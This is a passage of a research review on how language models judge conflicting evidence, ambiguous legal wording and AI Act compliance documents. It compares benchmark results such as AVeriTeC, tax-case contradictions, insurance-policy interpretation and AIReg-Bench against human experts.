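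A confidence threshold blocks low-confidence verdicts, but the models' confidence was usually high. It averaged 0.90 when they wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when they gave a correct verdict on a one-sided claim, so any threshold that removes many of the errors also removes many correct answers. Xu also looked for uncertainty in the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to the verdict words, but the model writes its reasoning first, and by the time it reached the verdict, its chosen word had a probability of almost exactly 1.

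For the structural check, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into parts and marked the evidence on each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. When Xu used these marks to produce the verdict, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%. The check did better as a veto on the panel's verdicts, but it flagged only 13 of the 28 errors and wrongly flagged 21 of 100 one-sided claims. In one case, it blocked a correct verdict that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, because the evidence on a minor detail was mixed. *AVeriTeC* reports a similar problem with its baseline, which labelled a claim "conflicting" whenever any piece of evidence seemed to contradict the rest. Only about 10% of those labels were correct, and the wrong ones often occurred because the software mistook added context for refutation.

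The panel-based remedies ended up with almost the same trade-off:

| Version of the panel | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| One "conflicting" vote is enough | 10.0% | 67% |
| Confidence of at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Structural check as a veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Structural check plus confidence of at least 0.85 | 8.7% | 64% |

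Each remedy removed roughly half of the errors on conflicting claims but lowered accuracy on one-sided claims by 11 to 14 points. In Xu's sample, that means losing about one correct verdict for each error prevented. Conflicting claims are much rarer in AVeriTeC as a whole, though. Its development set has 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones, and with that mix the single-vote rule would lose around 14 correct verdicts for each error it prevented. The rule could still be worth using if a wrong verdict does serious harm and a human can quickly resolve a deferred one. Xu's own proposal combines the structural check with a confidence threshold, but its advantage over the threshold alone was small enough to be due to chance, and at some settings the threshold alone did better.

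Self-decomposition, where the model lists the evidence on each side before deciding, helped three of the four newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 30% to 22%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 48% to 39%. Mistral Small 4's error rate didn't clearly change. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved much of its reduction by labeling claims "conflicting" more often. It made 17 fewer errors on conflicting claims but mislabeled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. gpt-oss-120b improved without mislabeling more one-sided claims this way.

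### How far to trust the conflict labels

Nobody has independently confirmed that the claims labelled "conflicting" really are. Xu planned a blind review by two people but completed only a trial round of 20 claims. One reviewer identified three claims on which an assessor should preserve the conflict, and the other identified two different ones. In a separate pass, one person judged that 9 of the 20 claims had no determinate answer, often because they gave no date or relied on words such as "unfair". Xu's rates therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, and some of the supposed errors may be reasonable readings.

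Fact-checking systems have struggled with this label for years, possibly for the same reason. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports scores near zero on it across several prototypes and attributes them to a shortage of examples, since less than 7% of the training claims carry the label. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in AVeriTeC's second shared task, a competition between fact-checking systems, no entrant scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting or the insufficient claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that all systems in a 2026 competition on claims combining images and text also scored close to zero on both. These systems had to find their own evidence, so their scores aren't comparable with Xu's.

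The comparison with insufficient evidence is also imprecise, because the AVeriTeC sample has only 35 claims with insufficient evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of 9% could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. The VitaminC set is larger but more artificial. Its contradictory sentences come from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit, so some of the conflicts are just updates, where choosing the later version may be correct.

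Xu switched off or minimised the newer models' reasoning, which is probably the study's most important limitation for anyone using a current system. In the main test, each model also judged each claim only once. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting service, with the same prompt and claims, 22% of its verdicts changed.

### Contradictory facts in tax cases

A test of reasoning models on tax law produced a similar result. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) took 91 short American tax cases and made versions in which a necessary number was missing or two facts contradicted each other. They gave six models the relevant statute, asked for the tax due, and told them to return no answer if the facts didn't determine one.

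In one case Alice earned $39,212, and she and her husband Bob filed separately. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated her tax as $6,621. Sadowski and Chudziak then added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, without removing the original one. GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621. When they asked it in a separate call whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, it identified the contradiction.

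This was typical of the four models that were accurate on the unaltered cases: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus. All four reason step by step by default, and they solved 89% to 97% of those cases. On the 108 contradictory versions, they withheld an answer at most 15% of the time and repeated the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. Yet they flagged 75% to 83% of the same contradictions when asked to check the facts. The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got most of the unaltered cases wrong, so their answers to the contradictory ones are hard to interpret.

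The models were much more likely to withhold an answer when a number was missing than when facts conflicted. When a number was missing, the four accurate models withheld an answer in 27% to 92% of cases and almost never produced the original answer. The difference is partly because nobody can calculate tax on an unknown income, whereas a contradiction leaves the model with a usable value at every step. The comparison is also uneven because Sadowski and Chudziak removed numbers but contradicted facts such as marital status.

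As a remedy, they ran the check alongside the calculation and withheld the answer whenever the check found a contradiction. This raised the share of contradictory cases left unanswered to between 71% and 83% across all six models, and lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by at most about five points. That is a far better tradeoff than Xu's structural check achieved, probably because the contradictions were more obvious. A couple can't file both jointly and separately in the same year, and the four accurate models caught at least 95% of those conflicts. They caught only 30% to 59% of conflicts about dependants. "Has a child" and "no dependants" can both be true, because a child counts as a dependant only after meeting tests of age, residence and support. Contradictions in real legal files are often of this kind.

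The check was useless for finding missing facts because it flagged something as missing in 80% of the unaltered cases. This was usually a detail that a strict reader could ask for but that is assumed in the benchmark.

### When a conflict has an answer

Some conflicting evidence still supports a definite verdict. In the earlier example, a safety policy's annex contradicts its main text on audits. If the policy also included a clause giving the main text precedence, that would resolve the conflict, and an assessor that answered "conflicting" would be over-correcting.

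Models handle conflicting evidence poorly in biomedical research, where one study may be much stronger than another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models sets of conflicting abstracts and asked for one main conclusion, with the opposing findings noted as limitations. The models included GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both newer than any that Xu tested. Reviewers had kept only conflicts in which one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example because it came from a randomised trial. Even when told that the evidence conflicted and how to handle it, the models matched the reviewers' conclusions only 4% to 34% of the time, depending on the model. An automated analysis attributed 69% of the failures to models not committing to a main conclusion.

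The format of the answer may explain much of why this looks like the opposite of Xu's result. Xu's models had to choose one label, and a definite label was available. The biomedical models wrote their answers in prose, where it is easy to list both sides without reaching a conclusion. They also tended to underestimate disagreement when asked to classify it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models attributed 35% of the unresolved conflicts to differences in study conditions and called 30% of the milder conflicts compatible.

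Prose doesn't guarantee balance either. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write short reports on 100 topics from documents that disagreed. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and note conflicts changed this share by only one or two percentage points, and raised it for Qwen3-32B. However, the measure is harsh on careful writing, because a report that attributes opposite findings to different sources may contain two "conflicting" claims even though a reader would consider it balanced.

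When models do choose between sources, they don't always have good reasons for their choice. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent source more consistently than the one described as more reliable. In policy work, an amendment overrides the text it amends, but a press release doesn't override a regulation just because it's newer. None of these studies tested models on policy documents that contradict themselves, so how well models apply such rules hasn't been measured.

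## How do models handle legal wording that has more than one reasonable meaning?

When a legal text supports two readings, the phrasing of the question can affect which one a model reports. This is the best-documented finding on unclear wording, although it comes mostly from older models. There is much less evidence on how often models omit a reasonable second reading when they are free to mention it, because the main experiments made them choose a single answer.

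### Ambiguity, vagueness and deliberate openness

An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, and the reader has to choose between them. In *United States v. Deleon*, an American court had to decide whether a person is "physically restrained" when someone keeps them from moving by threatening them with a gun. The phrase could require contact or a barrier, such as tying a person up or locking them in, or the threat could be enough. The phrase comes from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which courts interpret much like a statute.

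A vague term has one meaning with unclear borders. If a city bans vehicles from a park, the ban clearly covers cars and not shoes, but it may or may not cover mobility scooters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the example of an ambulance, which raises a slightly different doubt. An ambulance is certainly a vehicle, but the city may not have meant to keep it out.

Defining a term can remove an ambiguity but usually leaves some vagueness. If the guidelines counted threats as restraint, a judge would still have to decide whether a gun visible in a waistband was threatening enough. A model assessor should give each reading of an ambiguous term and the verdict that follows from it. If the term is vague instead, the model should report that the case is borderline and explain the considerations on each side.

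Legislators sometimes leave terms open on purpose. Open wording gives courts and agencies room to deal with varied cases, and it lets people who disagree about the outcome agree on a text, which is why diplomats often use it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add, drawing on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, that some uncertainty can make people pay attention. When planners removed markings and signals from certain streets, for example, drivers slowed down because they had to watch for pedestrians and other cars. When drafters leave a term open for any of these reasons, the text contains no hidden answer, and a model that supplies one makes a decision the drafters left to somebody else.

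### What does "ambiguity collapse" add?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced the idea of ambiguity collapse, where a model settles on one of several legitimate readings, in a conceptual paper published in March 2026. Their paper helps explain why collapse matters, but they did not measure how common it is. They exclude words that have only one sensible meaning in context, and they accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful.

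*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* was a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, report that an American judge asked chatbots about this contract and the Sentencing Guidelines in 2024. The judge, Kevin Newsom, wanted evidence of what the words ordinarily mean. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model answered some prompts with an unqualified yes and others with the opposite. But "landscaping" can mean making land look better, maintaining its plants or changing it in other ways. A judge would normally set out the competing readings and give reasons for choosing one, which a higher court could then review.

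Three of the risks they describe matter most for policy analysis. The first is that users lose sight of other reasonable readings. An analyst who asks whether a company gives evaluators "appropriate" access, and gets a yes, may never learn that a stricter reading would have given a no. A single answer can also hide that a case is borderline, as when an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts". Older software has the same problem. The US tax authority's online assistant asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and taxpayers who rely on the result may later find that courts disagree.

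When a model reduces an ambiguous term to one meaning, its answer can also hide a value judgement. Choosing between meanings of "fair" or "qualified" involves deciding what matters, but the answer looks like a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which different models used different implicit definitions of "hate speech". An organisation that changes its model supplier could therefore change its policy without noticing.

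If a statute leaves the meaning of "reasonable" to a regulator, the regulator has to justify its reading, and the people it regulates can appeal. The remaining risk is that by adopting a model's reading, the regulator gives part of that choice to the company that trained the model.

Officials can also settle on one reading and ignore the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models raise a greater concern because they apply the same tendencies to far more cases, people tend to treat their output as final, and they work outside the procedures that let people challenge human decisions. The point about scale seems the strongest. Whether anyone can challenge a decision depends on how an organisation uses the model, since a decision that a model drafts and an official signs can still be appealed.

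Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that making models more consistent wouldn't solve the problem. They discuss a study in which a panel of models applied principles that Anthropic had written for training its AI. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. The study's researchers proposed tightening the rules or the way models interpret them, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people could differ too. They argue that full agreement might have been worse, because nobody would have noticed that there was a choice to make.

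### Do models read words as ordinary people do?

American judges often interpret a text by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand it. Newsom argued for consulting chatbots because they learn from such a wide range of writing that they can predict how people use words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In each one, a policyholder suffers a loss that the policy may or may not cover. The team asked 15 models about every scenario, wording the same question nine ways. The models were GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, all of them already old when the team first posted the study in October 2025.

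The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama show how much the wording mattered. The team tested a base version and one trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each version's answer meant the policyholder was covered.

| Wording of the question | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 20% | 43% |
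| Is John covered, no or yes? | 7% | 45% |
| Is John *not* covered? | 14% | 87% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 67% | 1% |
| Do you agree that John is *not* covered? | 23% | 47% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 83% | 32% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 4% | 34% |

A consistent model would have the same figure in every row. The order of the answers barely affected the instruction-trained version, but its responses changed dramatically when the question contained "not" or asked for agreement. This suggests that it often misunderstood the question rather than changing its interpretation of the policy. For a court, the effect would be much the same, since a lawyer could try different wordings until one produced the desired answer.

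Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario (15 models, 138 scenarios) produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. That figure makes the models look worse than they were, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that John is *not* covered, which confuses people as well. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for all nine wordings on only 5 scenarios, but for at least seven of them on 125 (91%). Three of the smaller models gave the same verdict on every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question, whatever had happened to the policyholder.

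The team then compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study, about 30 per scenario. They measured agreement using R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. With its best wording, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the instruction-trained Llama 0.52. No other model got above 0.27. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is generous because the team used the human answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts.

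GPT-4 also tended to be more one-sided than people. The team's fitted line implies that about 80% of people answered "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on that answer, and about 30% still did when it put all its probability on "not covered". Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating these probabilities as the model's confidence. But a judge who saw only GPT-4's verdict would not know how many ordinary readers disagreed.

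In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The question was specifically about how people would understand "internal source", which may have drawn GPT-4's attention away from the fact that paint isn't water.

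Newer models seem less sensitive to changes in wording. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its answers were fairly robust to changes in wording but still didn't match people's well. GPT-5 has since been superseded too.

The wording effects and the mismatch don't directly measure ambiguity collapse, because the models had to choose between yes and no, while the people in the survey could answer "can't decide". A model that would have explained both readings in a normal conversation couldn't do so here.

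### Are models less reliable than people?

In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Hoffman argue that critics hold models to a higher standard than people. They reanalysed a study in which Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract questions, all from hard-fought appeals. By their calculation, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on at most 3% of rewordings for two of the questions, 2–9% for a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% for the other two.

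They also compared models with individual people, using another part of Choi's study of the ordinary meaning of words. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the group's average. For GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was about 20 to 24 points.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single human reader would be more reliable. It supports Newsom's proposal less, because a judge who asks a model about ordinary meaning wants to know how the public as a whole understands the words. A model that is as far from the average as a random member of the public is a poor substitute for a survey. The uneven results are still useful, because if verdicts flip mostly on contested questions, flipping may be a sign that the wording is unclear. Some detection methods use this idea.

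### Going beyond what a court decided

Courts settle the meaning of many unclear terms, but a model can still report a reading that the court didn't adopt. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, partly covers this error under "adjudicative overreach", a broader category in which a model moves from helping a judge to making the judge's decision. The benchmark's developers wrote true and false statements from real Korean decisions, and three attorneys checked them. Thirteen models judged whether each statement was true. Many of the false statements in the overreach category used a judge's language, such as "the court finds that the facts are established".

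The best models did well on the 175 overreach items. The benchmark uses an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here averages performance on true and false statements. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.882 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.877, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.664 and the weakest model 0.375. The developers conclude that overreach is "not particularly prevalent". Omission was a much bigger problem, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.533 on statements that left out something legally important.

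One example of overreach comes from a case in which Korea's Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. GPT-4o accepted a summary arguing that it would be more balanced to treat the contract as voidable, meaning valid unless that party cancels it, even though the court had already settled the point.

A different error in the same case is closer to attributing to the court a position it did not take, although the developers class it as hallucination. A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court's reasoning, when it had rejected it. The summary also reduced decision-making capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold, replacing a vague legal standard with a precise one that the court never adopted.

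These scores measure whether a model can spot overreach in a statement somebody else wrote, not how often it would overreach in its own summaries. A model could reject "the court finds" in a true-or-false test and still add its own view of the law when it writes freely.

### Can models predict what the drafters would have written?

The best evidence that models can sometimes resolve unclear legal texts comes from Arbel and Hoffman's own experiment, published in August 2026. Studies of interpretation usually have no agreed right answer, so Arbel and Hoffman created one by hiding a clause in real contracts and asking people and models to work out from the rest of the document what it provided.

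One of the three contracts was between a talent agency and a rapper. The rapper slips, gets hurt and cancels the show, but the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show didn't take place, unless the agency's own gross negligence was to blame. The other two contracts covered a lawyer's fee and a supply of plastic bottles. Participants chose from four answers, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

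The participants included 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. Arbel and Hoffman then tested the same models on clauses from 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026.

| Who answered, and what they had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Members of the public, three contracts | 55% |
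| Lawyers and judges, three contracts | 59% |
| Models, three contracts | 88% |
| Models, same questions without the contracts | 68% |
| Models, 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Of these, clauses that followed the usual rule | 94% |
| Of these, clauses that departed from it | 60% |

The models clearly beat the lawyers, although the researchers recruited only a small group of lawyers, partly through alumni contacts. The models also did well on contracts filed after the training cut-offs for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so they can't have relied on memory alone.

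But much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. Their accuracy was 43 points above chance without the contracts and 63 points above chance with them. About two-thirds of the advantage therefore remained without the contracts, the same proportion that Arbel and Hoffman attribute to general expectations about deals. Removing the contract made no clear difference for the lawyer's fee and the bottles, but it reduced accuracy almost to chance for the talent agency.

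The models were also weaker on details. When a follow-up question asked about the limits or consequences of the hidden clause, they got both parts right 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. They never got both right in the bottle case. The clause let the manufacturer charge either the current market price or the cost of raw materials plus storage. In 81 of the 84 runs where the model had answered the first question correctly, it chose the contract price, which appeared prominently elsewhere in the document.

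All six models also got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. If each model had missed 13% of contracts independently, the chance of all six missing any particular one would have been about five in a million. In an exploratory check using another model, Arbel and Hoffman found that all five clauses reversed a usual market or legal rule. For example, one let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence of what an unusual document means, which gives some support to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' worry about consistency.

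### From contracts to statutes and policies

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that their method might extend to wills, treaties and perhaps statutes, but they didn't test it on any of these. Contracts suit the method because lawyers broadly agree that the aim is to give the parties the deal they intended. They have no such agreement about statutes. Some judges look for what the legislature intended, and others for what the words meant to the public. Hundreds of legislators may also have voted for the same sentence for different reasons.

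Arbel and Hoffman also limit their claim to gaps where the parties agreed on a point, or would have agreed had they thought about it. When parties leave something open because they disagree, there is no shared intention to recover. This happens in contracts with phrases such as "reasonable efforts". In statutes, disagreement may be the main reason a term is unclear, because open wording lets opponents support the same bill. A model could still predict what a typical legislature would have written, but using that prediction would favor one side of a disagreement that this legislature chose not to settle.

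Contracts and statutes also differ in consent. Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that both sides can contest. They also propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties to a contract name the model before any dispute arises, so that neither side can later choose one that favours it. A legislature could name a model in a statute, but the people bound by the law wouldn't have agreed to that model.

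For company policies, the larger problem is that an assessor usually has a different task from a court. A court may have to supply a contract's missing term to resolve a dispute. An assessor needs to know whether the company made a commitment, so a missing term may be the most important finding. Suppose most AI companies promise outside testing before release, but one company's policy promises only to work with evaluators "where appropriate". A model could correctly predict that a typical company would have promised more, but it would be overinterpreting the policy if it credited this company with promising outside testing before release.

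The 60% accuracy on unusual clauses makes this worse, because assessors often read policies to find where a company departs from normal practice, and a model that relies on what is typical is most likely to be wrong there. The multiple-choice test also doesn't show whether the model would have noticed that the document left the point open, since no option in the three main scenarios allowed for that.

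The method could still work for some parts of a statute. Definitions, penalties and procedural rules often follow earlier laws, and other sections refer back to them. Researchers could hide a definition and test whether models recover it from the rest of the act. To test whether models respect a legislature's choice to leave a term open, researchers would also need to include terms the legislature never defined and count "the statute leaves this open" as the right answer.

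## Do models score compliance documents more generously than experts?

Some models score compliance documents more generously than experts, but others are slightly stricter, and the same model can be generous on one task and strict on another. The most direct evidence comes from *AIReg-Bench*, a test of AI Act compliance judgements that Marino and colleagues first published in October 2025. On average, five of its ten models scored documentation more generously than legal experts, and the other five scored it slightly more strictly. All ten models are now old. A February 2026 revision kept the same ten, and there appear to be no published results for newer models.

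### What the benchmark asks

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess them against its requirements before selling them in the EU. *AIReg-Bench* covers five of the Act's articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation they write for these assessments, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation of one article.

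Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for probable compliance. The models scored the same excerpts on the same scale, using the same system descriptions and articles and very similar instructions. The team then compared each model's score with the median expert score.

One excerpt describes SafeRoute, an invented system that warns traffic managers about hazards. Outlying neighbourhoods have about 35% of the area's roads but supply less than 12% of the incident reports in SafeRoute's data, and its risk scores there are too low. The documentation admits this at length, describes some partial fixes and refers to a warning for users. The experts scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3, because the company had documented the problem thoroughly but hadn't solved it. An assessor that credited the thoroughness alone would have scored it too high.

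### Five generous models and five strict ones

The table shows how often each model scored an excerpt above, at or below the experts' median, starting with the most generous.

| Model | Above | Same | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | 54.2% | 44.2% | 1.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | 42.5% | 53.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 4 | 30.8% | 58.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 39.2% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
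| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 57.5% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.5% | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 20.8% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |

Signed bias ran from +0.742 for o3 mini to −0.225 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 close to zero. The generous models missed by more than the strict ones. o3 mini scored 65 of the 120 excerpts too high, by an average of 1.4 points, and only two too low. These figures understate its generosity, because no model can overrate an excerpt that the experts gave a 5. About 31% of the individual expert scores were 5s. If the medians followed the same pattern, o3 mini overrated nearly four in five of the excerpts it could have.

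Neither a model's maker nor its size predicts whether it will score generously or strictly. Among OpenAI's models, o3 mini and GPT-4o were generous, while o3 and GPT-5 were slightly strict, which is some evidence that they weren't simply favouring text written by another OpenAI model. Two of the smaller models were among the most generous, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was strict. Legal training didn't prevent generosity either. Marino and colleagues also tested two versions of Saul, an open model trained on legal material, and the larger one had a signed bias of +0.792, a larger bias than o3 mini's.

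Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most negative bias, but it was also the closest to the experts on most measures. It was within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. In a further test on 60 excerpts, the team checked whether each model could replace each of three experts, by comparing how close the model's scores and that expert's scores were to the other experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

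### Asking for harsher scores

The standard prompt told the models to be "rigorous but fair". With GPT-4o, Marino and colleagues also tried asking for scores that were "critical" and "harsh but fair", omitting any instruction about tone, and giving only the article's number instead of the text of the law.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Signed bias | Average error | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
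| "Rigorous but fair" | +0.458 | 0.558 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| No instruction about tone | +0.492 | 0.575 | 0.759 | 0.842 |
| "Harsh but fair" | +0.125 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.791 |
| Without the text of the law | +0.583 | 0.717 | 0.654 | 0.752 |

The average error is the distance from the experts' median, whether above or below it. The harsh prompt cut the bias by almost three quarters but increased the average error and worsened both measures of agreement.

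The first two columns together show why. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o overrated some excerpts by a total of 61 points and underrated others by a total of 6. With the harsh prompt, it overrated by 46 points and underrated by 31. The harsh prompt therefore reduced overrating by 15 points but increased underrating by 25, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from new errors that cancelled out old ones. A team that checked only the signed bias would have concluded that the prompt had nearly fixed the problem.

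Withholding the law made GPT-4o more generous, with 78 points of overrating and 8 of underrating. This may be because the specific requirements in an article give a model reasons to mark a document down, and without them it judges by whether the document sounds responsible. But the model also became less accurate overall, so some of the change may be guesswork. These tests covered a single model that has long been superseded, and a newer one may respond differently to being told to be harsh.

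### How much weight can the expert scores bear?

Marino and colleagues consider the experts' agreement (an alpha of 0.651) too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from the two annotators with opposing biases. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the team kept both annotators' scores to avoid choosing its data after seeing the results. Some disagreement was inevitable because no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards detailing its requirements weren't finished.

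Those two annotators differed by about 1.5 points, more than the roughly one point between the most generous and the strictest model. A different panel could easily have made GPT-5 look slightly generous instead of slightly strict. It is much less likely to have made o3 mini look strict, because that model scored 65 excerpts above the median and two below.

The experts found most of the synthetic excerpts believable, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. The larger problem is that the excerpts tend to disclose what is wrong with the system, as SafeRoute's does. Marino and colleagues wanted flaws in the system itself, so they told GPT-4.1 mini not to invent violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. A real company trying to pass an assessment has a reason to write less about its weaknesses. Since models often reach a verdict even when key facts are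 missing, they may well be more generous with real documentation than with these excerpts.

*AIReg-Bench* also had no inconclusive verdict. The instructions warned the experts against automatically choosing 3 when uncertain, so the scale doesn't distinguish an excerpt with mixed evidence from one with too little. The benchmark can therefore show that a model scored a document too high, but not whether the model filled a gap, misread the law or gave too little weight to a flaw it had noticed.

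### Lenient on research papers

Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the strict side in *AIReg-Bench*, but in a test on medical research it was one of the two lenient models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, all run in November 2025, with clinicians and scientists in South Africa. The models and experts assessed 24 papers bearing on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people, with three experts assessing each paper.

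Part of the task was to check each paper against ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. A paper gained a point for each criterion it helped to fulfil, lost a point for each one it refuted, and got zero for each one it left uncertain or didn't examine. Both Gemini models gave significantly higher totals than the experts because they often credited papers for a criterion when the support was indirect or absent.

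The clearest example was a paper that related changes in mouse populations to breast cancer rates. The Gemini models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10. To score it that high, they had to accept that a correlation established, among other things, the order of events, the effect of dose and even how to prevent the disease. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the papers but interpreted the criteria too broadly.

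GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano gave ratings close to the experts'. Adding either model to a panel of three experts as a fourth member didn't significantly change the panel's overall agreement, though with only 24 papers the researchers could have missed a small bias. GPT-5 rated the strength of the evidence slightly lower than the experts did, and each model once gave no credit for a criterion that all three experts thought the paper helped to fulfil. The researchers considered the model's reasoning valid both times.

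The Gemini models' leniency also varied between questions about the same papers. They rated the papers' reliability much as the experts did, but were most generous when judging what the findings proved. This may explain the difference from *AIReg-Bench*, where the documents often state their own flaws and the model mainly has to judge how serious they are. With the cancer papers, the models had to judge how much the indirect evidence could show. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Still, an organisation can't assume that a model that was strict on a benchmark will be strict with the organisation's own documents.

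Long documents may add to the problem. A human evaluator found 13 contradictions in the papers, and only two of the four models found any of them when reading the full text. When the researchers showed the models just the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. The models also found some contradictions that the evaluator had missed, and reported a few that didn't exist. An assessor that overlooks a contradiction in a compliance file will probably score the file too high. *AIReg-Bench* is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because its excerpts are short and each covers a single article.

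### Grading judgments and course descriptions

Two other comparisons with experts found clear limits in models' judgements but are weaker evidence about generosity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam included a multiple-choice test and a written judgment in a practical case, and none of the models passed the written part.

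The team also had GPT-4o grade written judgments using eight criteria drawn from the official exam documents. The choice of legal provisions and the reasoning from the facts were worth 30 points each, and structure, drafting and language made up the remaining 40. GPT-4o's grades often differed from the official examining committee's. Karp and colleagues concluded that models can't yet replace human examiners in this field.

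The system that wrote the judgments was also built to be generous about formal requirements. The chamber has to check these before considering the merits of an appeal, for example whether a representative attached a power of attorney. If the case description didn't mention a requirement, the system treated it as met. If the description indicated that the appellant hadn't met it, the system wrote that the appellant had corrected the defect in time when asked, unless the description clearly ruled this out.

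That rule is reasonable for an exam, where examiners leave out details that don't affect the answer. On a real file, it would turn missing evidence into a finding of compliance. The designers understood the difference, because they let the system label the merits of each allegation "undecidable" when crucial facts were missing or contradictory. Anyone testing a compliance tool should therefore check the surrounding software for rules like this, as well as checking the model for bias.

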